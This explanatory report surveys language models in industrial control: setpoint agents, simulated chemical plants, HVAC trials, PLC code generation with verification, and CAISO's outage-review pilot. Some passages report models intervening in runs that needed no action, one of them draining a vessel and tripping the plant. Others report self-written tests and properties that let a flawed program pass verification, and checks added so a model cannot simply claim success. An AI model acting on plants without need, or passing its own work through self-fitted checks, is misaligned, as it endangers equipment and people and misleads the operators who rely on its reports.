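Engineers can test a PLC program at its thresholds because they know where the thresholds are. A language model can give different outputs for identical prompts, and a slight change in a reading might produce a very different answer. Setting the sampling temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Hofmann and colleagues gave typed commands to models connected to a Siemens PLC. GPT-5 increased the motor speed by 10 when asked to reduce it by 10, and another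 model carried out an increase of 20 twice.

A reversed sign shifts the phase by 180 degrees at every frequency, so running a loop slowly does not protect against it. The best model in that test got 49 of 50 commands right. At the same error rate, an agent making a decision every 15 minutes would make about two wrong decisions a day, though typed commands and control decisions are different tasks and the true rate could be higher or lower. Some of these errors are easy to make harmless. For example, if a command sets the speed to 120 instead of adding 20, sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.

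Supporters of closed-loop control can reply, as with grid controls, that it is enough to limit the model's effects. Du and Chan write the model's output as

$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta$$

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. If a conventional controller beneath the model stays stable under bounded disturbances, and δ is bounded, then the whole system stays near its intended state. How near depends on the size of δ and on the time between decisions. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, and they identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's main open problem.

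Their template assumes a known, low probability of large errors, which would be hard to establish for rare emergencies. A fixed limit in code avoids that assumption. With the pumping station's limits of 50 and 70 psi, δ cannot exceed 20 psi whatever the model outputs. The limit works best for setpoints, because moving the target of an ordinary linear loop does not change its phase margin. Changing a controller's gain (how strongly it reacts to an error) changes the margin and can make a stable loop oscillate. If an agent is allowed to adjust gains, every change needs a stability check.

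A stable loop can still be at the wrong setting. A pipe may be held steadily at 50 psi when the hydrants need 70 to fight a fire. Whether an agent is suitable for a slow loop therefore depends on whether any permitted setting could do serious harm at the wrong moment, and on whether the agent outperforms the rule it replaces. In the heating simulation by Wang and colleagues, the checker already had an expert rule that gave the correct action at every step, and the system used that action when the model ran out of attempts, so the rule alone would have done the same job almost instantly.

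### Designing the controller offline

A language model can also contribute from outside the control loop. It can propose a controller or tune an existing one, and a PLC then runs the result on its usual scan cycle, so the model's response time and dropped connections no longer matter. Du and Chan find that this arrangement offers the strongest guarantees, because engineers can verify the finished design with established methods before it reaches the plant. Their examples include agents that propose and refine feedback controllers and tools that generate PLC code.

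The check can be quick for a simple pressure loop. If the model proposes doubling the controller's gain, an engineer can calculate the new crossover frequency and phase margin and reject the change if too little margin remains. The calculation is the same whether a person or a model proposed the change.

However, the guarantee depends on how accurately the plant was described. Pumps wear and valves stick, so a gain that was safe in the calculation may not suit the equipment two years later. Offline design also loses much of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive, because the finished controller can only do what it was programmed to do.

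Someone will then want to retune the controller more often. If an agent does this every hour and loads the result without review, the agent is again part of a closed loop. The loop has an hour's delay, and the agent can now change the controller's program instead of a single setpoint.

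## Experiments with language models as controllers

A slow control loop gives a language model enough time to answer, but the answers also have to be good. Researchers have tested language models as controllers for buildings and process plants, nearly always in simulation.

Other kinds of machine learning had already run real equipment. In 2018 Google let neural networks control the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes the networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and software picked the one that would use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the choice again before applying it. Google reported energy savings of about 30 per cent. In 2022 the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR reported that a reinforcement-learning program had run a distillation column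 in a working plant for 35 days. Reinforcement learning finds a control strategy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, using a score to measure how well each attempt works.

Both systems had to learn a particular plant first, which a language model might not need to do. Song and colleagues tested this in *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control* (2023), using GPT-4 to control simulated buildings. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. At each step, the prompt contained the objective, a few examples of earlier states and actions, and the current readings, and GPT-4 replied with a heating or cooling action. GPT-4 performed about as well as a reinforcement-learning controller.

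### Heating and cooling

Most of the work since then has been done in simulation. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). Fifteen of the studies dealt with control, and 12 of those used only simulated buildings. The reviewers judged none of the 66 ready for use in industry.

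The main exception is a trial in a working office. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gave a commercial-scale generative model the temperatures, the number and location of occupants, past data and workers' comments on their comfort. The model chose target temperatures for different times of day. Energy use fell by up to 47.92 per cent compared with the office's normal operation, and comfort improved by up to 26.36 per cent. Neubauer and colleagues say the trial lasted about seven and a half weeks, over two periods, and class it as human-in-the-loop control.

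Conventional controllers have achieved similar savings in real buildings:

| Controller | Reduction in HVAC energy |
|---|---|
| Language model, about 7.5 weeks | Up to 48% |
| Model predictive control, 2 months | 40% |
| Rules driven by occupancy sensors, 13 months | 43% on workdays |
| Published rule-based sequences (ASHRAE Guideline 36) | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, same study as the row above | 66% |

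The second row comes from a trial that Sawada and colleagues cite, the third from *A longitudinal field study of sensor-driven occupancy-centric HVAC controls*, and the last two from *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024). The buildings, climates and starting points differ, so we cannot use the table to rank the methods. The results suggest that many kinds of controller can save 40 per cent where the existing settings are wasteful. The office trial is good evidence that a language model can run a heating system for several weeks and save energy, but weak evidence that it did better than a set of rules would have.

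The margin is smaller against a stronger baseline. In their review, Neubauer and colleagues describe a language-model system for a hospital's chillers that saved 1.9 per cent more energy than an expert's policy and took about 2 seconds per decision. Its developers called the work a field study, but according to the review they ran the system in a simulation calibrated to the plant.

### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

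A chemical plant's automatic controls are tuned for normal conditions. When conditions become abnormal, an operator has to work out the cause and respond. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) gave this job to language models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that researchers have used since the 1990s to compare control methods. The simulation includes interlocks that shut the plant down when, for example, the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals.

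The language model supervised ordinary control loops that ran every 36 seconds. Software called the model when an alarm sounded and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. The model received a summary of alarms, trends and remaining safety margins. It could move a setpoint within limits, switch on either of two protective functions engineers had built beforehand, or start a prepared procedure such as a 25 per cent production cut. It could also shut the plant down or do nothing, but it could not operate a valve directly.

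Alhazmi wrote 13 scenarios. Five needed no intervention, five caused a trip under the ordinary control loops, and three called for a change of product that those loops could not deliver. Each scenario ran three times with different measurement noise. A run failed if the plant broke a hard limit and tripped, or if the model shut the plant down, though the model never did.

| Added to the ordinary loops | Trips in 39 runs | Runs with a correct diagnosis at some point | Cost per run |
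|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | – | – |
| Conventional advanced control | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 0 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 1 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 74% | $0.07 |

These models matched the plant's purpose-built control without any training on the plant, which is a strong result. It is a weaker argument for language models, because a fixed table of alarm responses also kept the plant running. The table cut production when the pressure became critical and switched on the protective functions when an alarm persisted. The conventional advanced control included both functions, and the ordinary loops had tripped only because Alhazmi had left those functions off.

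The models did better at explaining what was wrong. Sonnet 5 at high effort named the true cause in all 15 runs that would otherwise have tripped, and the rule table did so in two. The scoring was generous because one correct diagnosis at any point in a run was enough, and the models' final diagnoses were right less often. An operator who knows the cause can still send someone to fix it, but the rule table gives little help with this.

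Sonnet 5 was also more cautious than the conventional control. In the dangerous scenarios it ran one of the plant's main feeds about 19 per cent lower, which kept the pressure further from the trip point but reduced production. The models also intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action. This did no serious harm in 41 of them, but in the other, GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that would have passed on its own, drained a vessel and tripped the plant.

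The results depended heavily on how the software presented the data. In one scenario, the plant was supposed to switch to a lower product grade. When the summary listed the target and the measurement side by side, Sonnet 5 did nothing in any of the three runs, leaving the grade 13.6 percentage points off target. When the software also calculated the difference and included it in the summary, the model brought the grade to within 0.2 points of the target.

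### Checking an action before applying it

A range check can reject an extreme setpoint, but an allowed setpoint may still be unsafe, depending on how the plant responds. Several designs therefore simulate each action first. Alhazmi's software simulated the next six hours of plant operation with the proposed change and again without it. It would reject the change if the plant tripped in the first simulation but not the second.

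This simulation never rejected anything Sonnet 5 proposed at high effort. Alhazmi then repeated the 39 runs with every check switched off, and the plant still stayed within its limits each time. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) reported much less reliable proposals. Depending on the scenario, the language model suggested unsafe actions in 10 to 70 per cent of runs. Ordinary code checked the suggestions against the plant's piping diagram and a list of forbidden actions, and it caught every invalid suggestion of the kinds it was written to catch. It would miss an unsafe action that fits the diagram and isn't on the list. The two studies used different scenarios and definitions of a bad action, so a plant's operators could not assume that their own agent would behave like Alhazmi's.

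In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) replaced the plant simulator with a general forecasting model, which would be much cheaper to set up. They used recordings from SWaT, an experimental water-treatment plant, and focused on the level of one tank with a critical limit of 1,000 millimetres. In 15 trials, they added artificial disturbances to the recorded readings, without operating any pumps or valves.

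The design works in four steps:

1. TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google, takes the last 720 readings and predicts the next 24. If the predicted peak is below the limit, nothing else happens.
2. Otherwise, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the forecast and an extract from the plant's manual, and proposes three ways to drain the tank. Each has a rate and a duration.
3. Code rejects any proposal that would add water, drain more than 60 millimetres per time step, or last less than 5 or more than 50 steps.
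4. The software estimates the effect of each remaining proposal and selects the one with the lowest peak. If no proposal lowers the peak, it does nothing.

The estimate in the last step is a subtraction:

$$\hat{y}'_t = \hat{y}_t + \mu \cdot \min(t+1,\ \delta)$$

Here ŷ is the original forecast, μ is the drain rate (a negative number) and δ is the duration. A drain of 50 millimetres per step for five steps lowers the forecast by 50 millimetres at the first step and by 250 millimetres from the fifth step onwards.

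TimesFM predicted that the tank would pass its limit in 8 of the 15 trials, and the chosen drain brought the predicted peak back under the limit in 5 of those. Gopali and colleagues report this as 5 of 15, compared with 4 and 2 for two older types of forecasting network. But the version with 4 successes, which used an LSTM network, had predicted only 4 breaches and prevented them all. In every case, "prevented" means that the forecast stayed below 1,000 after the drained amount was subtracted, and no water level in the experiment responded to a drain.

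A more basic weakness of the formula is that its estimate can never show a drain doing harm, because μ is always negative by this stage, which makes the adjusted forecast lower than the original at every step. The test in step 3 already excludes proposals to fill an overfull tank, though Gopali and colleagues credit the forecasting model with blocking them. The estimate also has no lower limit. A drain of 60 millimetres per step for 50 steps is within the permitted ranges and would remove 3,000 millimetres from a tank holding about 1,000.

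### When the prediction is wrong

The trials also show how far forecasts can differ. In the tenth trial, TimesFM predicted a peak of 1,119 millimetres, while the two older networks predicted 957 and 963. The system ordered a fast drain and recorded its largest improvement, 215 millimetres. If the older networks were right, the system drained a tank that was in no danger. A forecast that is too low would be worse, because if it stays below the limit, it never triggers the language model or the check.

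A faulty sensor can mislead every part of the system. Gopali and colleagues describe two of their three disturbances as sensor errors, which would not change the level in a real tank. The forecast starts from the false reading, the language model responds to the forecast, and the check confirms that draining will help. To catch such an error, the check needs other information, such as a reading from a second level sensor or a comparison of the water flowing in and out. Alhazmi's summary included such comparisons and reported instruments whose readings disagreed.

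Even a detailed simulator can be wrong about a plant that has just developed a fault. Alhazmi's software had to estimate the disturbance from measurements, and it sometimes approved actions that later contributed to a trip. It also checked only one action at a time. In both of GLM-5.2's failures, a series of changes that each passed the check gradually pushed a vessel to its limit. In one, the model had correctly diagnosed the problem and begun the right treatment, but then abandoned it. After each change, code could compare the plant's behavior with the earlier predictions and stop accepting further changes if the gap grows. That would catch some slow failures, but it would also stop the agent during unusual events, when an operator might most want its help.

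### Compared with model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is the established method for this kind of problem. It uses a mathematical model of the plant to find the best sequence of actions over the next few hours, applies the first action, takes new measurements and calculates again.

Microgrids, small local grids with their own generators and storage, show what it does well. Suppose a microgrid has solar panels and a battery, and the controller decides every 15 minutes how fast to charge. If losses are ignored, it solves

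$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} p_k\, g_k\, \Delta t \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k\,\Delta t,\quad x_{\min} \le x_k \le x_{\max}$$

where *p* is the price of electricity, *g* the power bought from the main grid (demand minus solar output plus charging), *u* the charging rate and *x* the energy in the battery. The battery's limits are part of the calculation, so every plan it returns respects them, at least according to the model. A language model could write a sensible schedule for the same day, but other code would have to check the arithmetic, and a solver can find the cheapest schedule in well under a second.

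A language model would be more useful when the problem changes in a way that nobody programmed the controller to handle. An operator might write that the site's clinic is receiving vaccines tonight and needs enough stored energy to run its refrigerators until morning. The language model could turn this into a higher minimum charge between 22:00 and 06:00, and MPC would plan within that limit. Neubauer and colleagues consider advising a conventional controller in this way the most credible near-term use. One system they reviewed, which advises an MPC controller, cost 1 to 3 cents each time it tuned the controller.

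This arrangement still depends on the language model interpreting the request correctly. When Hofmann and colleagues told a model to lower a motor's speed by 5, it set the speed to 5. MPC would follow a wrong target too, so an operator should see the new value before it takes effect.

A language model may also help after a fault, because MPC relies on a model of the plant that the fault can make inaccurate. Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested fault recovery on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor, using agents built on two small OpenAI models. The agents look up how the equipment is connected, propose a recovery plan, and test it against the interlocks and a simulation. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a safety system takes over. Both models produced valid plans quickly enough for both processes.

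Language models may also cope better with conditions that differ from those a controller was trained on. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna manage a simulated wheat field for 241 days. It did about as well as a reinforcement-learning program in the weather and soil the program had trained on, and better when they moved both controllers to another location. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) compared simpler designs and found that access to past data helped a language model adapt to new objectives but could make it more sensitive to constraints.

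Sawada and colleagues argue that building an MPC model for every room in an office is expensive, and that a language model avoids this work. But engineers who want to simulate the agent's actions in a plant need the same kind of model, and once they have built it, they have done much of the work for MPC. A language model therefore saves the most where nobody simulates its actions. Skipping simulation is reasonable for an office thermostat with a narrow range but hard to justify for a reactor.

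### Average results and worst cases

A controller could cut energy use by 40 per cent over a month and still let a server room overheat one afternoon, so for safety the number and size of violations of operating limits matter more than the average energy saving.

Alhazmi counted failures, but there were few chances for them to occur. If the 39 runs were independent, a result of no trips would still be compatible with a true trip rate of up to 7 per cent. But the three runs of each scenario differed only in measurement noise, and counting each scenario once raises the upper limit to about 20 per cent. Alhazmi also sampled each model's replies only once, so the study cannot show how often the same model would fail in an identical situation. Neubauer and colleagues cite a building study in which repeated runs produced different recommendations.

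Short simulations also leave out slow changes. Over two simulated days, no heat exchanger fouls, no valve wears out and no vendor replaces the language model with a new version. Operators also make no changes of their own while the agent is working. Real equipment adds further difficulties, such as the slower decisions on Vyas and Mercangöz's laboratory heaters. Alhazmi notes that nobody has measured the gap between simulation and reality for language models controlling a process plant.

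Longer trials could settle part of this for buildings. Neubauer and colleagues want systems that respond to occupants' comfort to run for at least one full heating or cooling season. No such system in their review had run that long. A year-long trial in a chemical plant would provide much less evidence about emergencies, because a well-run plant has few. Most of the evidence about plant emergencies will have to come from simulation, with many more than 13 scenarios, including some for which engineers have not already built the right response.

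## Language models that write controller programs

A language model can also write the program that a PLC runs, which keeps the model out of the control loop. The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines the languages for these programs. Ladder logic looks like the wiring diagrams of the relay panels that PLCs replaced. Function block diagrams connect boxes with lines, and a box such as a timer can keep its own memory from one scan to the next. Structured text looks like an ordinary programming language, and most research on writing PLC programs with language models uses it.

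### A motor-start program with a mistake

This structured-text program starts and stops a pump motor:

```
PROGRAM PumpStart
VAR
    Start    : BOOL;  (* TRUE while someone presses the start button *)
    StopOK   : BOOL;  (* TRUE unless someone presses the stop button *)
    Overload : BOOL;  (* TRUE when the motor draws too much current *)
    Motor    : BOOL;  (* output to the motor's switch *)
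END_VAR

Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND StopOK AND NOT Overload;
END_PROGRAM
```

In a real program, an engineer would also assign each name to a terminal on the PLC. On the right-hand side of the last line, *Motor* still has its value from the previous scan, so the motor keeps running after the operator releases the start button. It stops when someone presses the stop button or the motor overloads. The stop signal is normally on, so a broken wire also stops the motor.

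Suppose a language model leaves out the brackets:

```
Motor := Start OR Motor AND StopOK AND NOT Overload;
```

This line compiles, but structured text evaluates AND before OR, so *Start* alone now turns the motor on. A quick test would miss the problem, because the motor starts when the operator presses and releases the start button and stops when the operator presses stop. But if the start button sticks down, neither the stop button nor the overload signal can stop the motor, and it can burn out unless a separate device cuts the power.

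The mistake is easier to see in ladder logic. The correct program looks like this:

```
|--+--[ Start ]--+--[ StopOK ]--[/ Overload ]--( Motor )--|
|  |             |                                        |
|  +--[ Motor ]--+                                        |
```

In the faulty version, the start contact would have its own path to the output, bypassing the stop and overload contacts.

### Why these programs are hard to generate

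Language models learn to program from public code, but much industrial control code is confidential. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) based the test tasks in *PLCWorld* on 2,201 industrial project files and documents but could not publish the originals. For *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub and earlier research for structured text, and more than half of the 301 tasks they kept came from three repositories. Researchers have studied ladder logic even less. According to *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026), companies exchange real programs as graphical ladder diagrams, but no earlier verification test set covered them.

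Manufacturers also implement the standard differently. *AutoPLC* (2024) reported that code from Claude 3.5, a general-purpose model, compiled in 27 per cent of tasks in Siemens's TIA Portal and 58 per cent in CODESYS, two programming environments. A system that looked up examples and functions for each platform exceeded 90 per cent on both, at an average cost of $0.13 per task. *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation* (Ogundare, Ekpo and Wiggins, 2026) describes the same problem for companies that want to switch from Rockwell to Siemens controllers, whose ladder instructions don't match and whose engineering tools are proprietary.

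Code that compiles may still act at the wrong moment. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a program was supposed to turn on a light when a sensor detected motion. The generated code called the timer before giving it the latest sensor reading, so the light came on one scan late.

Other errors depend on the equipment. Kim and colleagues describe a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper takes longer than expected, the lift rises without the workpiece. A program that waits for a sensor to confirm the grip avoids the problem, but to write it, the model needs information about which sensor is there and what its signal means.

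In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) gave a language model the signal list, labels and existing program fragments for a machine that sorts metal discs. They still had to explain where the disc magazines were and which way the belt moved.

### Generate, compile, verify and repair

Researchers soon began sending the results of automatic checks back to the model instead of relying on its first answer. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) combined a language model with a grammar checker, a compiler, a formal verifier and user feedback. In tests on a small model factory, the rate of successful generation rose from 47 to 72 per cent. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) automated the process by using separate agents to plan, write, debug and verify the code. With GPT-4o, its code passed verification on 68 per cent of easy tasks and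 42.3 per cent of medium ones, but there were only 23 tasks in total.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, built one of the most thorough recent versions. It works as follows:

1. The agent reads the project's variable names, function blocks and conventions so that the new code will fit.
2. The language model writes the requested part of the program.
3. The agent compares the code with the requirement, using a checklist that the developers wrote. It asks, for example, whether every output receives a value and whether the program would keep regulating on a faulty sensor.
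4. A compiler checks the code within the whole project. The agent repairs the first error and compiles again, because one mistake often produces several messages.
5. The software runs a test copy of the program, forces the inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with the requirement.
6. If a check fails, the model edits the code and every check starts again, because even a small edit can break something that worked before. After two failed repairs for the same check, the software stops trying to fix it and reports the task as incomplete.

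Software outside the model compares each reported pass with the logs, so the model cannot simply claim success.

One test task came from a coking refinery. The program had to apply a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. The model's code compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. The error showed up when the software simulated low flow, and the model then corrected the line.

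Tu and colleagues also measured how much each check helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, on 65 tasks set in existing projects. They scored programs from 0 to 100 on how closely their outputs matched those of a reference program. The average score was 23 with no checks, 30 with the checklist, 44 when the compiler was added and 54 when the test runs were added too. Some of the gain from the compiler came about because code that doesn't compile scores zero. The test runs added 10 points even though they barely changed the number of programs that compiled. With all the checks, the system used almost four times as many tokens.

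### What model checking proves

A formal verifier of this kind is called a model checker. It takes a program and a property, which is a precise statement about the program's behavior, and considers every sequence of inputs that the program could receive. The result is either a proof that the property always holds or a counterexample. For the pump motor, an engineer might write

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{Overload} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{Motor})$$

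where **G** means "after every scan". The formula requires the motor to be off whenever the overload signal is on. The program has three inputs and one remembered value, all true or false, so there are only 16 cases to check. The version without brackets fails when *Start* and *Overload* are both true, and the model checker would report that combination.

Suppose the engineer had instead specified that the motor is off whenever someone presses stop and nobody presses start. Both versions of the program satisfy this property, so the model checker would prove it for the faulty one too. A program containing only `Motor := FALSE;` satisfies this property and the original one, although the pump would never run. Model checking proves only the properties someone wrote down, so the list has to include what the machine should do as well as what it must avoid.

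Larger programs have too many cases to list one by one. A 16-bit counter can hold 65,536 values, and each further variable multiplies the total. Model checkers therefore work with whole sets of cases at once, but they can still run out of time or encounter instructions they don't support. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes PLCverif, a tool that the physics laboratory CERN has used in production since 2019. PLCverif translates a Siemens dialect of structured text for several model checkers and gives engineers ready-made patterns for common requirements.

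Tu and colleagues used PLCverif to score finished programs. For programs without timers or decimal numbers, it determined whether a property held in 76 per cent of cases. For the 32 programs that used a common timer, it could not do so for any of the 174 properties. This was a limitation of their setup, since *ESBMC-Arduino* describes another tool that models timers scan by scan. Timers are common in control programs, so an engineer should check that a tool supports them before relying on it.

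Published verification rates also depend on what counts as a pass. Tu and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, accepted a program if it satisfied at least 80 per cent of its properties. A program with five properties could therefore pass while violating one, possibly the overload rule. The properties can also be wrong. When PLC engineers reviewed the 117-task version of the Agents4PLC test set, they found defects in the answer keys of 43 tasks, and Tu and colleagues eventually revised 53, so earlier results on these tasks may be unreliable.

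### From compiling to doing the job

Chen and colleagues ran each generated program alongside a reference program with the same inputs and compared every output after every scan, without using properties. Kim and colleagues connected the generated program to a simulated machine and checked whether the machine finished the job and whether it broke any safety rule on the way.

These are the results for GPT-5.5, which took part in all three studies:

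| Test | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles (Chen and colleagues) | 301 | 97% |
| Its outputs match the reference after every scan (Chen and colleagues) | Same 301 | 84% |
| It satisfies at least 80% of its properties, with SemaPLC's checks (Tu and colleagues) | 117 | 82% |
| Its outputs match the reference inside an existing project, with the same checks (Tu and colleagues) | 65 | 65 out of 100 |
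| It completes an easy or medium job on a simulated machine (Kim and colleagues) | 70 | 84% |
| It completes a hard job on a simulated machine (Kim and colleagues) | 30 | 25% |

The tasks differ, so the fall from 97 to 25 per cent reflects harder problems as well as stricter tests. Only the top two rows come from the same programs, and about one in eight of those that compiled did not behave correctly.

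Models seem to do worse on tasks with longer reference programs. Across eight models, 87 per cent of programs were correct when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, but only 49 per cent were correct when it had more than 80. The median reference program had 29 lines.

In Kim and colleagues' hard tasks, several independent jobs share the same equipment, so the program has to make one machine wait for another. On the hard motion tasks, 65 per cent of the GPT-5.5 runs that reached the simulator broke a safety rule, for example by issuing conflicting commands or making a prohibited movement. GPT-5.5 dates from spring 2026, and newer models may do better.

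The way programs are tested also affects the results. Chen and colleagues studied 157 programs from five models that compiled and ran but gave at least one wrong output. Checking only the last scan of each test would have missed 98 of these programs. A light that turns on one scan late is a typical case, because its output is correct again by the next scan. A brief wrong output is harmless for a light, but on other equipment it could start a motor.

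### When one model writes both the code and the tests

If the same model writes the program and the tests, a misunderstanding can end up in both. Kim and colleagues found an example when they ran their own adaptation of Agents4PLC. The task was to hand a workpiece to a receiver. The machine could confirm receipt only after the gripper let go, but the generated program waited for confirmation before letting go, so nothing moved. The system's generated properties required the same impossible order, so the program passed verification.

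Chen and colleagues tried to limit this problem with CycleGen, a system in which the model writes tests before it writes any code and does not see them while coding. The model then writes five programs and gets one chance to repair each one that fails to compile. The software picks the program that does best in the tests. Writing the tests first prevents the model from fitting them to its code, but it does not correct a misreading of the requirement.

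The average share of correct programs across eight models rose from 74.6 to 83.3 per cent, mostly because the models had five attempts. Choosing the first program that passed a compiler check would have given 81.7 per cent, so the model's own tests added only 1.6 percentage points. In a separate trial on 24 tasks, 63 of 138 usable test sets rejected the correct reference program at least once.

CycleGen, the more elaborate system, produces working programs more often, but an engineer still has as much reason to doubt any program that compiles. With GPT-5.5, it raised the share of programs that compiled from 97 to 99 per cent, but about one in eight of those that compiled was still wrong.

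### What vendors and product teams offer

Automation vendors now include language models in their programming software. Kersting and Benndorf name assistants from Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R, and note that none comes with data from a controlled evaluation. Their table of related systems lists what Siemens's assistant can do and also covers Spec2Control, SemaPLC and their own prototype. Spec2Control is a research system that builds function block diagrams from ABB's proprietary library, and a version of SemaPLC runs in KUKA's iiQWorks software.

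| System | Writes code | Compiles | Loads it onto a controller | Where an engineer steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Engineering Copilot for TIA Portal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kersting and Benndorf do not say |
| Spec2Control | Yes | No | Yes | At steps where the system has low confidence |
| Kersting and Benndorf's prototype for Mitsubishi controllers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Starts each compilation and confirms each download |
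| SemaPLC | Yes | Yes | A test copy, to check behavior | Tests on the actual plant and commissioning |

Loading code onto a controller changes its control logic, so an assistant that can do this is on the fifth rung of the ladder of access. It matters whether the engineer or the assistant starts the download, and whether the machine is running at the time. In Kersting and Benndorf's demonstration, the engineer started the download, chose to clear the controller's stored values and then started the PLC.

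Kersting and Benndorf's prototype has four levels of access: advice, code, compilation and deployment. None of these tests the program's behavior, so an engineer could deploy a program to the machine as soon as it compiles. The pump program without brackets would pass every automatic check before deployment. They acknowledge that a proper evaluation would need tests on hardware or review by experts.

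The productivity figures come from the developers. Spec2Control's developers report that it cut engineering effort by 94 to 96 per cent and that 98.6 per cent of the connections in its diagrams were correct. Tu and colleagues, many of whom work at KUKA or its parent company, Midea, report that internal projects cut PLC development time by an average of 45 per cent, but they don't describe how the projects measured this. A typical custom project took one person about a month, so the saving would be roughly two weeks.

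Spec2Control scored 98.6 per cent, while the best score for matching outputs in the study by Tu and colleagues was 65 out of 100, on 65 project tasks taken from the same ten plant descriptions. The two studies used different programming languages and models, but some of the difference probably comes from what they measured. A diagram can have nearly every connection right and still produce a wrong output because one is missing.

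### Whether generated code is the safer use

Supporters of generated code can point out that the finished program is deterministic and open to inspection. Engineers can read it, test it for weeks and keep a copy of exactly what the PLC runs. Mistakes are also easier to reproduce. In work by Hofmann and colleagues, GPT-5 increased a motor's speed instead of reducing it, but only on some commands. The same sign error in a line of a PLC program would occur every time that line ran, so running it once in a test would reveal the error.

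This advantage is smaller for code that runs only in an emergency. The faulty pump program can work for years, then fail when a start button jams during an overload. A reviewer would have to catch the mistake beforehand. If seven of every eight programs that compile are correct, a reviewer who has just approved several good ones may read the next less carefully. Better models could make this worse, because errors would become rarer and the programs longer. Chen, Kim and Tu and their respective colleagues did not measure how many errors an engineer would catch by reading the code. Kersting and Benndorf note that evaluations of conversational assistants have also not measured the mental effort the assistants require.

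An agent that adjusts setpoints may make more mistakes, but limits in separate code can keep each one small. When a model writes a whole program, the limits are often part of that program, so nothing outside it limits a mistake unless other equipment does. Generated code is the safer choice when a plant tests it properly before use, but if engineers approve it only because it compiled, a setpoint agent with firm limits is probably safer.

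The usefulness of the tests depends on who writes them. A second language model might avoid some of the first one's mistakes, but it could misunderstand the same ambiguous sentence in the requirement. An engineer who knows the equipment can write the properties to test before the model writes any code. Five properties are enough for the pump. The motor is off during an overload and while someone presses stop. When neither applies, it starts if someone presses start, keeps running after they release the button, and once stopped stays off until someone presses start again.

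## What grid operators have tried

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and test rigs, but grid operators have also begun to use language-model agents in daily work. These agents have limited access. They read and recommend, and people give the commands. The most detailed public example is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which balances supply and demand for most of the state and oversees reliability across much of the western grid through its RC West service.

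### Reviewing outages in California

In a control room, an outage usually means a piece of equipment is out of service, whether or not any customer loses power. Before a crew repairs a line or a generator, the owner sends the grid operator a request. Staff check each request because two jobs that are harmless on their own can be dangerous on the same day. If a town has three supply lines and any one of them can carry its full demand, the operator can release one for maintenance and the town will still have power if another fails, but if the operator releases two, the town will lose power if the third fails.

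Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that RC West receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 new transmission outage requests a day, and that about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing one day's outages takes about 40 staff-hours. If that covers all 700 new requests, each gets about three and a half minutes.

In 2025 CAISO began piloting Genie, a set of agents from the energy-software company OATI, where Khuhro is a senior vice-president. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how OATI first met more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked, then trained the models on past outages, operating procedures and CAISO's own dictionary of terms, and wrote artificial test cases. By July, operators were testing four agents one at a time so they could trace a wrong answer to the agent that produced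 it. One agent picks out important words in the free-text notes attached to a request and flags discrepancies. Another looks for similar past outages, and others combine the results into a nightly report.

*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, CAISO's technology chief and a senior adviser, describes the pilot's chat tool. An operator could ask it, for example, which maintenance requests might limit a particular transmission path the next day. The tool retrieves the relevant records and procedures before answering and cites them, which reduces invented answers and lets the operator check the source. Operators make the final decision on its suggestions.

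CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), still called Genie a pilot at the end of that year in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. The claim that it is in production use originates with CAISO but reached the public through the vendor, in Khuhro's write-up of a 2026 engineering conference where Gopinathan presented CAISO's results. According to Khuhro, Genie now analyses more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night. It checks the modelling and the effect on the market, compares each request with past ones and searches the text for keywords. Staff see the evidence behind each recommendation and retain final authority. They also have a map of spare capacity in each part of the grid, which did not exist before. The chief executive's August 2026 report to the board did not mention Genie.

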